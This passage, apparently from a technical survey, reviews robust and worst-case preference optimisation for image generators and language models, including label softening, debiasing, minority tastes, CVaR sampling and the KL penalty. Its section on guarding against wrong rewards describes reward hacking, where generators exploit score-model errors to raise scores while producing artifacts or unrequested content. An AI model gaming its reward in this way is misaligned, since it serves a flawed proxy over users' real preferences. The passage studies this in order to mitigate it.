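As α approaches 1 this becomes the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, which grows without limit as the margin falls. At α = ½ it is $4\big(1-\sqrt{\sigma(m)}\big)$, which never exceeds 4. The slope is the usual slope multiplied by $\sigma(m)^{1-\alpha}/\alpha$, so a badly ranked pair has less influence. In this simple case, the relative weights at α = ½ are the same as those of Dr. DPO with $\beta'=2$. Although the two methods start from different theories, both give less weight to badly ranked pairs, whereas worst-case optimisation gives them more.

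The name α-DPO also refers to an October 2024 method for language models that gives each preference pair its own target margin and is unrelated to α-divergences.

### Softening the labels: SmPO-Diffusion

Another option is to replace the yes-or-no label with a degree of preference. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Smoothed Preference Optimization via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models*, do this with PickScore. Their method, SmPO-Diffusion, scores both images, treats the higher-scoring one as the winner, and rescales the scores so that they span a range of 1 over the dataset. If the rescaled scores differ by $d$, the estimated probability of preferring the winner is $q=\sigma(d)$, and the loss is

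$$-\log\sigma\big(\gamma(2q-1)\,m\big).$$

Lu and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 10. The factor in front of the margin is then 0.5 for a score difference of 0.1 and 4.6 for the largest possible difference. When the two scores are equal, the factor is zero and the pair does not affect the model. In this case the loss approaches $\log 2$ and its gradient approaches zero, although Lu and colleagues write that the loss itself approaches zero.

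On Stable Diffusion XL, images from SmPO-Diffusion beat those from Diffusion-DPO in 86.7% of comparisons on 3,200 prompts, according to the score model HPSv2.1. But SmPO-Diffusion also changes how training produces the noised images. Where Diffusion-DPO adds random noise, SmPO-Diffusion runs the sampler backwards from the finished image for up to nine steps and then refines the result, to estimate the path that the model would have taken. Adding the parts one at a time to Diffusion-DPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5 shows that this accounts for most of the gain:

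| Training method | HPSv2.1 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO | 25.11 | 0.19 |
| With the sampler run backwards | 28.71 | 0.76 |
| With refinement as well | 29.01 | 0.78 |
| With softened labels as well | 29.31 | 0.89 |

Softening the labels contributed about 7% of the total gain in HPSv2.1 and 16% of the gain in ImageReward, so the 86.7% win rate is weak evidence for softening them.

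When PickScore chooses the winner, training also no longer uses the individual user's choice. PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, so it roughly predicts what a typical user of that application would choose given the prompt and images. This removes many accidental clicks, but also choices that reflect an unusual taste. Two users who disagree about a pair would get the same label, even though the paper's title refers to "varied human preferences".

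### Correcting a biased labeller: Debiased DPO

The methods so far infer errors from the model or a score model. With some trusted labels, a developer can measure the errors directly. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeDPO*, consider a small set of image pairs with human labels and a larger set labelled by a vision-language model, a network that reads both images and text. Their Debiased DPO minimises

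$$\underbrace{\text{average loss on all pairs, with machine labels}}_{\text{cheap but biased}}\;+\;\underbrace{\text{average over human-labelled pairs of }\big(\ell_{\text{human}}-\ell_{\text{machine}}\big)}_{\text{correction}} .$$

If the human-labelled pairs are a random sample, the correction removes the bias on average, however inaccurate the machine labels are. If the machine labels are all correct, the correction is zero and training benefits from all the data.

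The formula also answers the question of which pairs should count for more. Write $w$ for the weight of the correction on a human-labelled pair, which is the inverse of the share of such pairs in a batch. If the machine agrees with the human, the pair has the ordinary loss $\varphi(m)$. If it disagrees, the terms combine to

$$\varphi(-m)+w\big[\varphi(m)-\varphi(-m)\big]=\varphi(m)-(w-1)\,m .$$

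In the experiments, half of each batch had human labels, so $w$ was 2. With this weight and a margin of 0, a pair on which human and machine disagree has three times the effect of one on which they agree. Debiased DPO gives extra weight to surprising human choices, whereas Adaptive-DPO tends to give them less. It can do so because it assumes that the human label is correct and that errors come from the machine.

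Pham and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, of which 1,250 kept their human labels. The vision-language model agreed with the human labels on about 83% of the rest. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average PickScore was 21.71 when they mixed the two kinds of label, 21.91 with the correction, and 21.88 with human labels on all 5,000 pairs. On Stable Diffusion XL, the three scores were 22.61, 22.83 and 22.84. They had also used PickScore to select the 5,000 pairs, but on a random selection the method still scored higher than simple mixing (21.75 against 21.69).

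In a blind study, about 20 raters judged some 800 image pairs per comparison. Leaving out ties, they preferred Debiased DPO to simple mixing 57.3% of the time for visual quality and 54.1% for general preference. They slightly preferred full human labelling to Debiased DPO, choosing it 54.0% of the time for general preference. The correction therefore helps, though it seems to fall slightly short of replacing the missing labels.

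Random errors were easier to handle than systematic ones. When Pham and colleagues replaced the machine labels with coin flips, Debiased DPO scored 21.65 and simple mixing 21.56. The gaps between the methods were largest with model-based labellers and with a labeller biased towards animated over photorealistic images. Such labellers err in a consistent direction, so their labels teach the model a false preference rather than only weakening the true one.

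Systematic errors also undermine methods that give more weight to low-loss pairs. If a labeller consistently favours cartoons, the model learns the pattern and its loss on the wrongly labelled pairs falls. Pairs correctly labelled in favour of photographs then have higher losses and get less weight. Pham and colleagues included Dr. DPO as a baseline on Stable Diffusion 1.5, and it scored lower than Debiased DPO. They describe Dr. DPO as worst-case optimisation, but it favours low-loss pairs, so the result does not show how worst-case weights would perform on an image generator.

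### When the unusual label is a taste

Zhang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of minority label, mistakes and differences in taste, but Adaptive-DPO treats them alike. To illustrate differences in taste, they showed 25 people two images for the prompt "A human girl who used to be a cat, fantasy illustration". Eighteen preferred the left image and seven the right. Pick-a-Pic records the right image as the winner, so the person who made that choice was in the minority but hardly wrong. Lowering the weight of such pairs reduces the influence of a legitimate taste on the model. Li and colleagues likewise count both individual preferences and wrong labels as noise that α-DPO should resist.

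The choice of weights has a large effect on how such a split ends up in the model. Imagine a dataset in which every pair divides people 18 to 7. With Kullback-Leibler weights at temperature $\tau$, training minimises

$$\tfrac{18}{25}\,\sigma(m)^{-1/\tau}+\tfrac{7}{25}\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)^{-1/\tau},$$

where $m$ is the margin in favour of the majority's image. Setting the derivative to zero gives

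$$m=\frac{\log(18/7)}{1+1/\tau} .$$

Plain preference optimisation is the limit at very high temperature. For $\beta'$ above 1, setting $\tau=-\beta'$ gives the result for Dr. DPO.

| Method | Final margin | Implied share preferring the majority's image |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case weights, temperature 1 | 0.47 | 62% |
| Plain preference optimisation | 0.94 | 72% |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=2$ | 1.89 | 87% |
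| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | No limit | 100% |

Plain preference optimisation reproduces the actual split, worst-case weights move the model towards indifference, and Dr. DPO exaggerates the majority. At its default setting, Dr. DPO maximises the average probability of the recorded labels, which is highest when the model assigns all the probability to the majority's choice. This is the right result if the seven votes were mistakes and everyone really prefers the left image, but if they reflected people's tastes, the model ignores the preferences of more than a quarter of its users.

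A developer could still defend siding with the majority, because when a model must produce one image for an unknown user, the majority's choice will please more people. How unfair this is depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. If each pair divides people differently, everyone gets the image they prefer about 72% of the time. If the same seven people are always outvoted, they never get the image they prefer, however large the dataset becomes. The average scores can be the same in both cases.

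A single judgement per pair is not enough to tell a mistake from a minority taste. Several people judging the same pair would show whether they disagree, but not why. Knowing who made each choice helps, because tastes persist across a person's choices and slips mostly do not. For example, if a user picks the more stylised image in 40 of 50 pairs, someone choosing at random would do so at least that often about once in 80,000 tries. The user almost certainly prefers stylised images, even if the model has a high loss on many of those pairs.

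Image datasets contain only part of this information. Pick-a-Pic has an anonymous identifier for each user but no description of the person. A developer could group users by their choices and then train for the worst-off group, as Ramesh and colleagues did for language models with known groups. But Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts, so such groups would mix differences in taste with differences in subject. The users are also a self-selected community of online creators, as Pham and colleagues point out, and no weighting can recover the tastes of people who never used the application.

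HPDv2 provides even less information, since only one contractor ranked each group of images in its training set. The DIVE dataset (Rastogi et al., 2025) has many ratings per image from raters in known demographic groups. However, those raters judged whether generated images were harmful, not which of two images they preferred, so the dataset cannot directly replace preference pairs.

Label errors can make a worst-group objective put weight on the wrong group, even when the information about groups is good. Suppose 5% of the labels in one group are wrong at random and 30% in another, perhaps because its members answered carelessly. Even a perfectly fitted model then has an average loss of 0.20 on the first group and 0.61 on the second. A worst-group objective would keep almost all the weight on the second group, although the model has nothing more to learn from it. To avoid this, a developer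 could train a separate model on each group, measure the lowest loss it reaches on held-out pairs, and give weight only to the loss above that level. That estimate would be unreliable for small groups, which most need protection.

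## Guarding against wrong rewards and the worst images

Two methods for image generators guard against worst cases in the rewards or the generated images, rather than in the distribution of preference pairs. Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning trains a generator on the lowest reward-model score near each image. A CVaR sampler steers generation away from the lowest-scoring images for a prompt.

### How a generator exploits a score model

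Reinforcement learning needs a score for every image the generator makes during training, and this score usually comes from a reward model. Training pushes the generator towards anything that raises the score, including kinds of image that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Exploiting the reward model's errors in this way is called reward hacking.

*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for image and video generators, reports that the score typically keeps rising late in training while artifacts appear and colours become oversaturated. In *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026), the training score and PickScore, which was not used in training, rose together at first, but PickScore later stalled or fell. The generator had started to add people the prompt did not mention, and to drift towards an anime style when the prompt did not ask for a photograph.

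In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) tested score models on 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but one was sound and the other had a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb. HPSv2 scored the sound image higher in 53% of pairs, barely better than chance. ImageReward did so in 68%, and a widely used aesthetic score in only 42%. A generator can therefore produce broken images without losing much reward. Their training runs used Janus-Pro, which is not a diffusion model, but developers use the same score models for diffusion models.

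Reward hacking remains a problem even with more preference data. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a score model trained on around 5 million votes, but the training recipe still includes a separate penalty for reward hacking.

Plain preference optimisation is less exposed to a score model's errors, because it trains on fixed pairs and does not use the model to rate new images. It can still learn those errors if the model labelled the pairs.

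### Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning

Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare reward hacking to adversarial examples, images with tiny changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. They suspect that a score is least trustworthy where it is sharp, meaning that a very small change to the image would alter it a lot. Their method, published in March 2026, replaces the score $r(x)$ of an image with the lowest score within a distance $\rho$:

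$$\tilde r(x)=\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\delta).$$

For a small radius, the gradient shortcut from the Wasserstein set applies, with the step now going against the gradient:

$$\delta=-\rho\,\frac{\nabla r(x)}{\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert},\qquad \tilde r(x)\approx r(x)-\rho\,\lVert\nabla r(x)\rVert .$$

Suppose one image scores 0.300 with a gradient of length 2, and another scores 0.290 with a gradient of length 0.2. At $\rho=0.01$ their worst nearby scores are 0.280 and 0.288, so the second image ranks higher. The gradient penalty here applies to the score of a generated image, whereas in WDPO it applies to the loss on a preference pair.

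The second perturbation applies to the generator's weights $\theta$. It moves them a distance $\rho_w$ in the direction that lowers the score fastest. One training step then runs as follows:

1. Generate an image from a prompt and random noise, and compute its score.
2. Compute the image perturbation $\delta$ from the gradient of the score with respect to the image.
3. Compute the weight perturbation from the gradient with respect to $\theta$.
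4. Generate the image again with the perturbed weights, add $\delta$, and compute the score and its gradient.
5. Use that gradient to update the original weights.

The score model itself stays as it is. The extra generation and gradient computation roughly double the cost of an update.

Kim and Sim added this to four existing methods that train a generator by sending the gradient of a score back through the denoising steps. In every case the training score was HPSv2. The table gives results on HPSv2's own test prompts, without and then with the perturbations:

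| Model | Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 | 0.03 → 0.53 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 | 0.79 → 0.93 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 | 0.84 → 0.90 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | DRTune | 32.36 → 33.74 | 22.78 → 22.94 | 1.10 → 1.21 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | DRTune | 31.31 → 31.86 | 22.33 → 22.41 | 1.16 → 1.21 |

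(The paper's main table prints different ImageReward values for ReFL and DRTune on Stable Diffusion 1.5, including 1.45 for DRTune. The values here come from its ablation study, and its text also gives 0.90 for DRTune.)

All three scores rose in every row, including the two that training did not use. On Stable Diffusion 3, DRTune alone had lowered PickScore slightly below the untuned model's 22.40, a mild sign of reward hacking. Adding the perturbations raised it to 22.41. Kim and Sim also found gains on Flux.1-dev, a larger generator, where DRTune's ImageReward score rose from 0.93 to 0.96.

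Whether protection against wrong rewards caused the gains is less clear. A method that only guarded against wrong rewards would probably lower the training score while improving other results, but here the training score rose too. AlignProp's large gain seems to come mostly from fixing weak training, since AlignProp alone had raised HPSv2.1 only from 23.57 to 24.93. Comparing models at the same HPSv2.1 score would show whether the gains came from better optimisation or less exploitation of the reward.

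The direct evidence on sharpness has a similar weakness. During one training run on Stable Diffusion 1.5, sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). Any two quantities that drift in opposite directions during training would show such a correlation, even if neither affected the other.

The radius also limits what the method can correct. Kim and Sim found that a radius of 0.01 worked best for both perturbations. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so if the distance covers the whole image, as in the formula, an image perturbation of length 0.01 changes a typical value by about 0.00001, whereas one brightness level in an ordinary image file is about 0.004. The worst case therefore covers sharp spikes in the score but not broad errors, such as a general liking for anime or saturated colours. The weight perturbation can change the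 image more visibly, but only in ways that slightly different weights would produce.

Perturbing only the image raised ReFL's ImageReward score from 0.79 to 0.87, perturbing only the weights raised it to 0.88, and perturbing both raised it to 0.93. With DRTune, perturbing only the weights slightly lowered HPSv2.1 and PickScore, although Kim and Sim write that each component improves every score. They describe their study with 17 human judges as too small for firm conclusions. They leave an extension to DPO for future work.

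### The Kullback-Leibler penalty as a hidden adversary

A more common safeguard is the Kullback-Leibler penalty for diverging from the reference model, which is also the starting point of DPO. *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues, 2022) proves that maximising a reward with this penalty is the same as maximising the worst reward in a definable set.

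For a single prompt, let an adversary subtract $\Delta(x)$ from the reward of each image $x$. With $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty, the adversary may choose any change that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta(x)/\beta}\big]\le 1 .$$

For every such change, a model $\pi$ is guaranteed

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\Delta]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

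The right side is the penalised goal, so training raises a floor under the expected reward. The guarantee follows from Jensen's inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\Delta}{\beta}-\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi}\,e^{\Delta/\beta}\right]\le\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big]\le0 .$$

Multiplying by $\beta$ and rearranging gives the result. The worst change is $\Delta=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, which lowers the reward most for the images that the tuned model has made much more likely.

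Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, their rewards are 1 and 0, and $\beta=1$. The best penalised model produces the first image 73% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.73 and the penalty is 0.11, so the floor is 0.62. The adversary's worst change lowers the first reward by 0.38 and raises the second by 0.62. Both rewards are then 0.62, so favouring either image no longer raises the expected reward.

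A larger $\beta$ gives a larger set. The reward of an image can fall by at most $\beta\log(1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(x))$, which is $0.69\beta$ for an image that the reference model produces half the time and $6.9\beta$ for one it produces once in a thousand samples. The penalty therefore allows for the largest errors on unusual images, where score models are probably least reliable.

But the adversary can lower some rewards only by raising others. By Jensen's inequality again, the constraint prevents the average reward over the reference model's images from falling. The set therefore excludes a simple and important error. Suppose the score model has the two images the wrong way round, so their true rewards are 0 and 1. Then $\Delta$ is 1 and −1, and the left side of the constraint is $\tfrac12(e^{1/\beta}+e^{-1/\beta})$. This exceeds 1 for every finite $\beta$, so the set never includes the swap.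 With the swap, the tuned model's true expected reward at $\beta=1$ is 0.27, far below the floor of 0.62 and also below the reference model's 0.50.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same limit by a different argument. If two images are equally likely under the reference model, the score alone determines which one the tuned model favours. A stronger penalty weakens a wrong preference but does not reverse it.

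### What the penalty does in practice

Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate their theory on small decision problems and a grid world, not on image generators. He and colleagues provide numbers for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They trained it to draw legible text, with a text-recognition program as the reward, and measured other qualities with PickScore and HPSv3, a newer score model:

| Training | Text accuracy | PickScore | HPSv3 |
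|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 22.40 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 22.05 | 8.32 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 22.45 | 9.89 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 22.41 | 9.75 |

The penalty prevented the loss of quality, but text accuracy also improved less over the same 600 steps, so the model might have been at an earlier stage of the same decline. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) supports this explanation. Its runs with and without the penalty exploited the reward to a similar degree once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty mainly delayed the exploitation.

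GARDO's result suggests that a penalty can do more than cause delay if applied to the right images. GARDO compares each image's rank in the batch under the training reward with its average rank under two other score models, and penalises only the images whose training rank is suspiciously high, about 10% of them. Text accuracy matched that of training without a penalty, and HPSv3 stayed near its original level. GARDO also updates the reference model during training and rewards variety, so the selective penalty does not account for the whole result. Without the reward for variety, HPSv3 was 9.22. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) likewise reports that an adaptive penalty reduced one symptom of exploitation, blank white backgrounds, while rewards stayed high.

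This supports only a weak claim of robustness for plain preference optimisation. The Dr. DPO paper argues that DPO is implicitly robust, which is true in a narrow sense because of the link to the Kullback-Leibler penalty. A model at DPO's exact optimum has a lower bound on its expected reward that holds for every reward in the set. But the set only covers changes to the rewards for a given prompt, not changes in which prompts people write or how many users share a taste. It also excludes the kind of swap that occurs when a label error teaches the model to rank two equally likely images the wrong way round.

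The floor is also of little use for judging a particular DPO model. DPO treats $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. Substituting this reward into the guarantee gives a floor of exactly zero for any model, good or bad. Diffusion-DPO also only compares denoising errors on the collected pairs, and never measures the penalty on newly generated images.

### Steering away from the worst images

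A generator with a good average score can still sometimes produce a bad image. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (October 2026) presents a sampler meant to improve the worst images without fine-tuning the generator. The sampler treats the negative of a reward as a cost $c(x)$ and minimises CVaR, here the average cost of the worst 20% of images, plus a Kullback-Leibler penalty for departing from the original generator.

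The threshold formula for CVaR makes this practical. Once the threshold $\eta$ is fixed, the ideal sampler draws images with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\max(c(x)-\eta,0)}{0.2\,\beta}\right).$$

Images with a cost below $\eta$ keep their original relative probabilities, and those above it become rarer the further they exceed it. The researchers set $\eta$ for each prompt using 256 images from the unsteered generator.

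Generation takes 50 denoising steps. At each step before the last, the CVaR sampler makes 20 candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image. A separate network predicts how far the finished image's cost would exceed $\eta$, and the sampler picks a candidate at random, favouring those with a low predicted excess. The ordinary sampler does the same but uses the predicted cost itself. In one test, steering 512 images took 767 seconds with the ordinary sampler and 770 with the CVaR sampler, not counting the training of the networks.

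The experiments used a frozen Stable Diffusion 1.5 and two rewards. One was an aesthetic score, a network's prediction of how highly people would rate an image's appearance, on a scale of roughly 1 to 10. The other was the negative size of the image as a JPEG file. For the prompt "cat", the averages over five runs of 512 images were:

| Sampler | Mean aesthetic score | Worst 20% | Mean file size | Worst 20% |
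|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 5.88 | 5.46 | 96.0 | 123.4 |
| Ordinary steering | 5.92 | 5.52 | 73.0 | 89.7 |
| CVaR steering | 5.93 | 5.53 | 67.1 | 78.4 |

Before rounding, the CVaR sampler raised the mean aesthetic score by 0.012 and the average of the worst fifth of images by 0.019. The gain in the worst fifth is about three times its standard error, so it is probably real. Those images still scored 0.39 below the overall average, compared with 0.40 under ordinary steering. For "dog" the gain in the worst fifth was 0.033, and for "rabbit" it was 0.011, about the size of its standard error. People probably wouldn't notice such small differences in a set of pictures.

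The effect on file size was much larger, with reductions in the worst fifth of 13% for "cat", 21% for "dog" and 19% for "rabbit". The sampler can therefore move the tail of a reward that is easy to change. The pictures aren't necessarily better, because, as the paper points out, an image with less detail and smoother surfaces makes a smaller file.

Part of the improvement may come from stronger steering rather than from attention to the tail. Dividing by 0.2 multiplies the penalty on costs above the threshold by five. Suppose one candidate's predicted cost is one unit higher than another's. With the setting used for file size, an ordinary sampler gives the costlier candidate 82% of the other's weight, while the CVaR sampler gives it 37% if both costs lie above the threshold. The image experiments used the same $\beta$ for both samplers, so they did not test whether an ordinary sampler with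 stronger steering would do as well. Stronger steering would also explain why the CVaR sampler improved the mean, which it does not aim to do.

A test with another sampling procedure supports the same conclusion. Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of partly denoised images, here 32, and repeatedly copies the promising ones and drops the rest. With this procedure, CVaR steering reduced the worst fifth's file size only from 74.6 to 73.6 compared with ordinary steering, about one standard error, and increased the mean from 60.0 to 64.5. The sampling procedure mattered more than the objective, since ordinary steering with Sequential Monte Carlo had a better worst fifth than the original CVaR sampler, 74.6 against 78.4.

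The guarantees in the paper's title do not resolve the question either. They bound the distance between the sampler's output and the ideal distribution, but they assume exact sampling at each step, while the sampler actually chooses among 20 candidates. The bound also multiplies the prediction error by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the cost. If aesthetic scores span 2 points, that factor is $e^{20}$, about 485 million, at the settings used for images.

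The worst 20% here are the lowest-scoring images for one prompt, ranked by a single score. This does not protect a user whose taste differs from that score. Hong and colleagues' test of an aesthetic score also suggests that the lowest-scoring images may not be the ones with visible faults.

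## When worst-case training helps: theory and tests on language models

The direct tests of worst-case preference training come from language models. In most of them, a robust method beat plain DPO when the experimenters made the test conditions differ from the training conditions. It often also beat plain DPO when the conditions were the same, so part of the gain may come from gentler training rather than from protection against a shift.

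### Changing the mixture of two rewards

Xu and colleagues first tested KLDPO and WDPO on GPT-2. They trained a classifier to score texts for five emotions and used the anger and fear scores as rewards. GPT-2 generated two continuations of each prompt, and the researchers chose a winner according to a mixture of 10% anger and 90% fear. They then tested the models on mixtures ranging from 0 to 100% anger. Plain DPO did best when the mixture was close to the one used in training, but did much worse as the share of anger grew. KLDPO's and WDPO's scores changed little across the whole range, so they were worse than DPO without a shift and better under a large one.

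A model that learned less from the training preferences would also score more evenly. If it moves only a little towards fearful text, its score falls less when the reward shifts to anger. A plain DPO run with a larger $\beta$, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, would show how much of the benefit comes from learning less.

In a larger test, Xu and colleagues tuned Llama 3.2 1B on preferences from ArmoRM, a reward model that rates answers on 19 qualities. They trained on equal mixtures of two qualities and tested on five scores. Both robust methods beat plain DPO on all five scores for each of three training mixtures. One mixture combined correctness and helpfulness, which were also among the test scores, so the robust methods did better even on qualities used in training. Protection against a shift does not explain that improvement.

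A last set of experiments used a public leaderboard of six tests of general ability. Training used ArmoRM's overall score, and the leaderboard measures skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Language model | Method | Following instructions | Maths | Multi-step reasoning | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Plain DPO | 55 | 8 | 36 | 33 |
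| Llama 3.2 3B | WDPO | 62 | 6 | 36 | 34 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | KLDPO | 74 | 19 | 35 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Plain DPO | 62 | 3 | 44 | 37 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | KLDPO | 75 | 22 | 36 | 42 |

KLDPO raised the average score on both models, although the larger one lost 8 points on multi-step reasoning. The baseline looks weak, however, because after plain DPO the 8B model solved fewer maths problems than the 3B model. When Jian and Yang tuned the same 8B model with plain DPO on other data, it scored 75.4% on following instructions and 19.5% on maths, close to KLDPO's results. They used a $\beta$ of 0.1, ten times the value in Xu and colleagues' Llama experiments. KLDPO may therefore have limited the damage from a weakly regularised training run, which is useful but different from making a model robust to new preferences.

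### Several shifts at once: TPO

Jian and Yang tested TPO, their method with separate allowances for groups, prompts and labels, on a similar task. They trained on a mixture of 20% anger and 80% fear, and then changed the test data in four ways:

- The shares of six groups went from very uneven to equal. The groups came from a clustering algorithm applied to the texts, not from information about people.
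- In each prompt, a synonym replaced at most one word from a list of six, such as "happy" or "afraid".
- The mixture of rewards changed to 80% anger and 20% fear.
- All three changes happened together.

They measured preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs that the model ranks the same way as the labels. These shifts were mild. On Llama 3.2 1B, reversing the mixture lowered plain DPO's accuracy only from 88.8% to 86.9%.

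TPO did not reduce average accuracy on any of the four language models. The table compares its advantage over plain DPO, in percentage points, with and without a shift:

| Language model | No shift | Average of the four shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.1 | 4.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 5.3 | 5.2 |

If TPO's advantage came from robustness, it should be larger under a shift than without one. The results on the Qwen models fit that pattern. On the Llama models, the advantage was at least as large without a shift, so TPO seems to have made those models better in general.

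The same experiments included a retest of WDPO, with mixed results. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, WDPO was 2.0 points less accurate than plain DPO without a shift but 1.6 points more accurate under the combined shift, which is the trade-off one would expect from worst-case training. On Llama 3.2 1B, it was less accurate than plain DPO in both conditions, by 1.2 points without a shift and 0.7 points under the combined shift.

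### Noisy labels: DPO-PRO

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO, which guards only against errors in the preference probabilities, with Phi-3-mini, a small language model. A reward model supplied the true probability $q$ that one answer beats the other. For training they replaced $q$ with $(1-a)q + a(1-q)$, which has the same effect on average as reversing a share $a$ of the labels. They then used a reward model to compare the tuned model's answers with the preferred answers in the data. The win rates, in percent, were:

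| Labels reversed | Plain DPO | DPO-PRO, radius 0.008 | Radius 0.03 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.8 | 32.6 | 31.3 | 27.2 |
| 30% | 28.2 | 27.8 | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| 60% | 21.8 | 22.0 | 23.2 | 24.1 |

With clean labels, a small radius raised the win rate and a large one lowered it. At 30% noise, plain DPO was slightly ahead of all three versions of DPO-PRO, and Dr. DPO was further ahead, although Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO outperforms the baselines at every noise level on this measure. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, plain DPO also led with clean labels, at 43.8% against 43.2% for the best version of DPO-PRO.

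DPO-PRO showed its clearest advantage when 60% of the labels were reversed. At that rate, an answer that people prefer 90% of the time is labelled as preferred only 42% of the time. A model that learns these labels well learns the opposite of what people want, so any method that learns less will look better.

At a radius of 0.1, DPO-PRO barely changes the model when trained on such data. All the training probabilities lie between 40% and 60%, which is close enough to an even split at this radius to make the best margin zero, and the model already has that margin before training starts. DPO-PRO's win rate of 24.1% shows that leaving the model nearly unchanged is better than training it on reversed preferences. The relevant comparison is with the model before preference tuning.

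Kim and colleagues also tested DPO-PRO on a public-health task. A charity in India sends health messages to mothers but can make only a limited number of live calls each week, and a language model writes the formula that decides whom to call. Llama 3 8B was trained on 9,500 pairs of formulas judged by GPT-4o-mini. With clean labels, the win rate was 55.0% for plain DPO and 35.3% for DPO-PRO. With 30% of labels reversed, plain DPO fell to 45.0% and DPO-PRO rose to 63.9%. There is no obvious reason why noisier labels would improve a method by almost 30 points, and the data covered only 190 different requests, so chance may account for much of this difference.

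Jian and Yang ran a more targeted test of wrong labels, using only TPO's label penalty. Robust DPO, which corrects for random label errors, did best when they flipped labels at random. TPO was the most accurate at high flip rates when they instead flipped the labels of the most clear-cut pairs. The label penalty limits how large a margin the model aims for, so a confident wrong label does less damage.

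### Moving between existing datasets

Mandal and colleagues did not construct a shift. They trained on 400,000 examples from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection, and tested on two other collections, HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench. Such differences are closer to what a developer would meet than a change in a reward formula, although they still do not separate one group of people from another. The table shows the preference accuracy of robust DPO with a total variation set:

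| Language model | Radius | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 0 (plain DPO) | 60.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.2 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 62.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.8 | 64.4 | 70.6 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 1.0 | 64.5 | 64.5 | 62.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 (plain DPO) | 69.5 | 75.5 | 67.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.2 | 70.1 | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8 | 72.1 | 79.6 | 73.1 |
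| Mistral 7B | 1.0 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |

Accuracy on held-out data from the training collection did not fall, even at a radius of 0.8, where the adversary can move four fifths of the weight. This is surprising because the method should sacrifice average performance. Training made only one pass through the data, and the extra weight on badly ranked pairs may have made the model learn faster. At this radius, Mistral gained more on the two new collections than on the original one, while Gemma gained less on them.

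The results for robust reward models were less encouraging. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, Gemma 2B averaged 72.3% with ordinary training and 72.9% with robust training at a radius of 0.2, a difference within the standard error. The average fell to 61.0% at a radius of 0.4 and 46.4% at 1.0. For Mistral 7B, every radius lowered the average, from 79.3% to between 63.2% and 78.8%.

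Mandal and colleagues highlight a 23-point gain on a set of maths problems at a radius of 0.4, but that figure comes from a single run on Gemma, which could have done well by chance. Over five runs at the same radius, average accuracy on all reasoning tasks was 52.1%, compared with 66.8% for ordinary training.

They also made the reinforcement-learning stage robust by giving more weight to prompts where the model earns low rewards. With Gemma, accuracy changed by no more than about two points on any of the three collections. With Mistral, the ordinary version ranked only 31% to 42% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, so beating it is little evidence that robust training helps.

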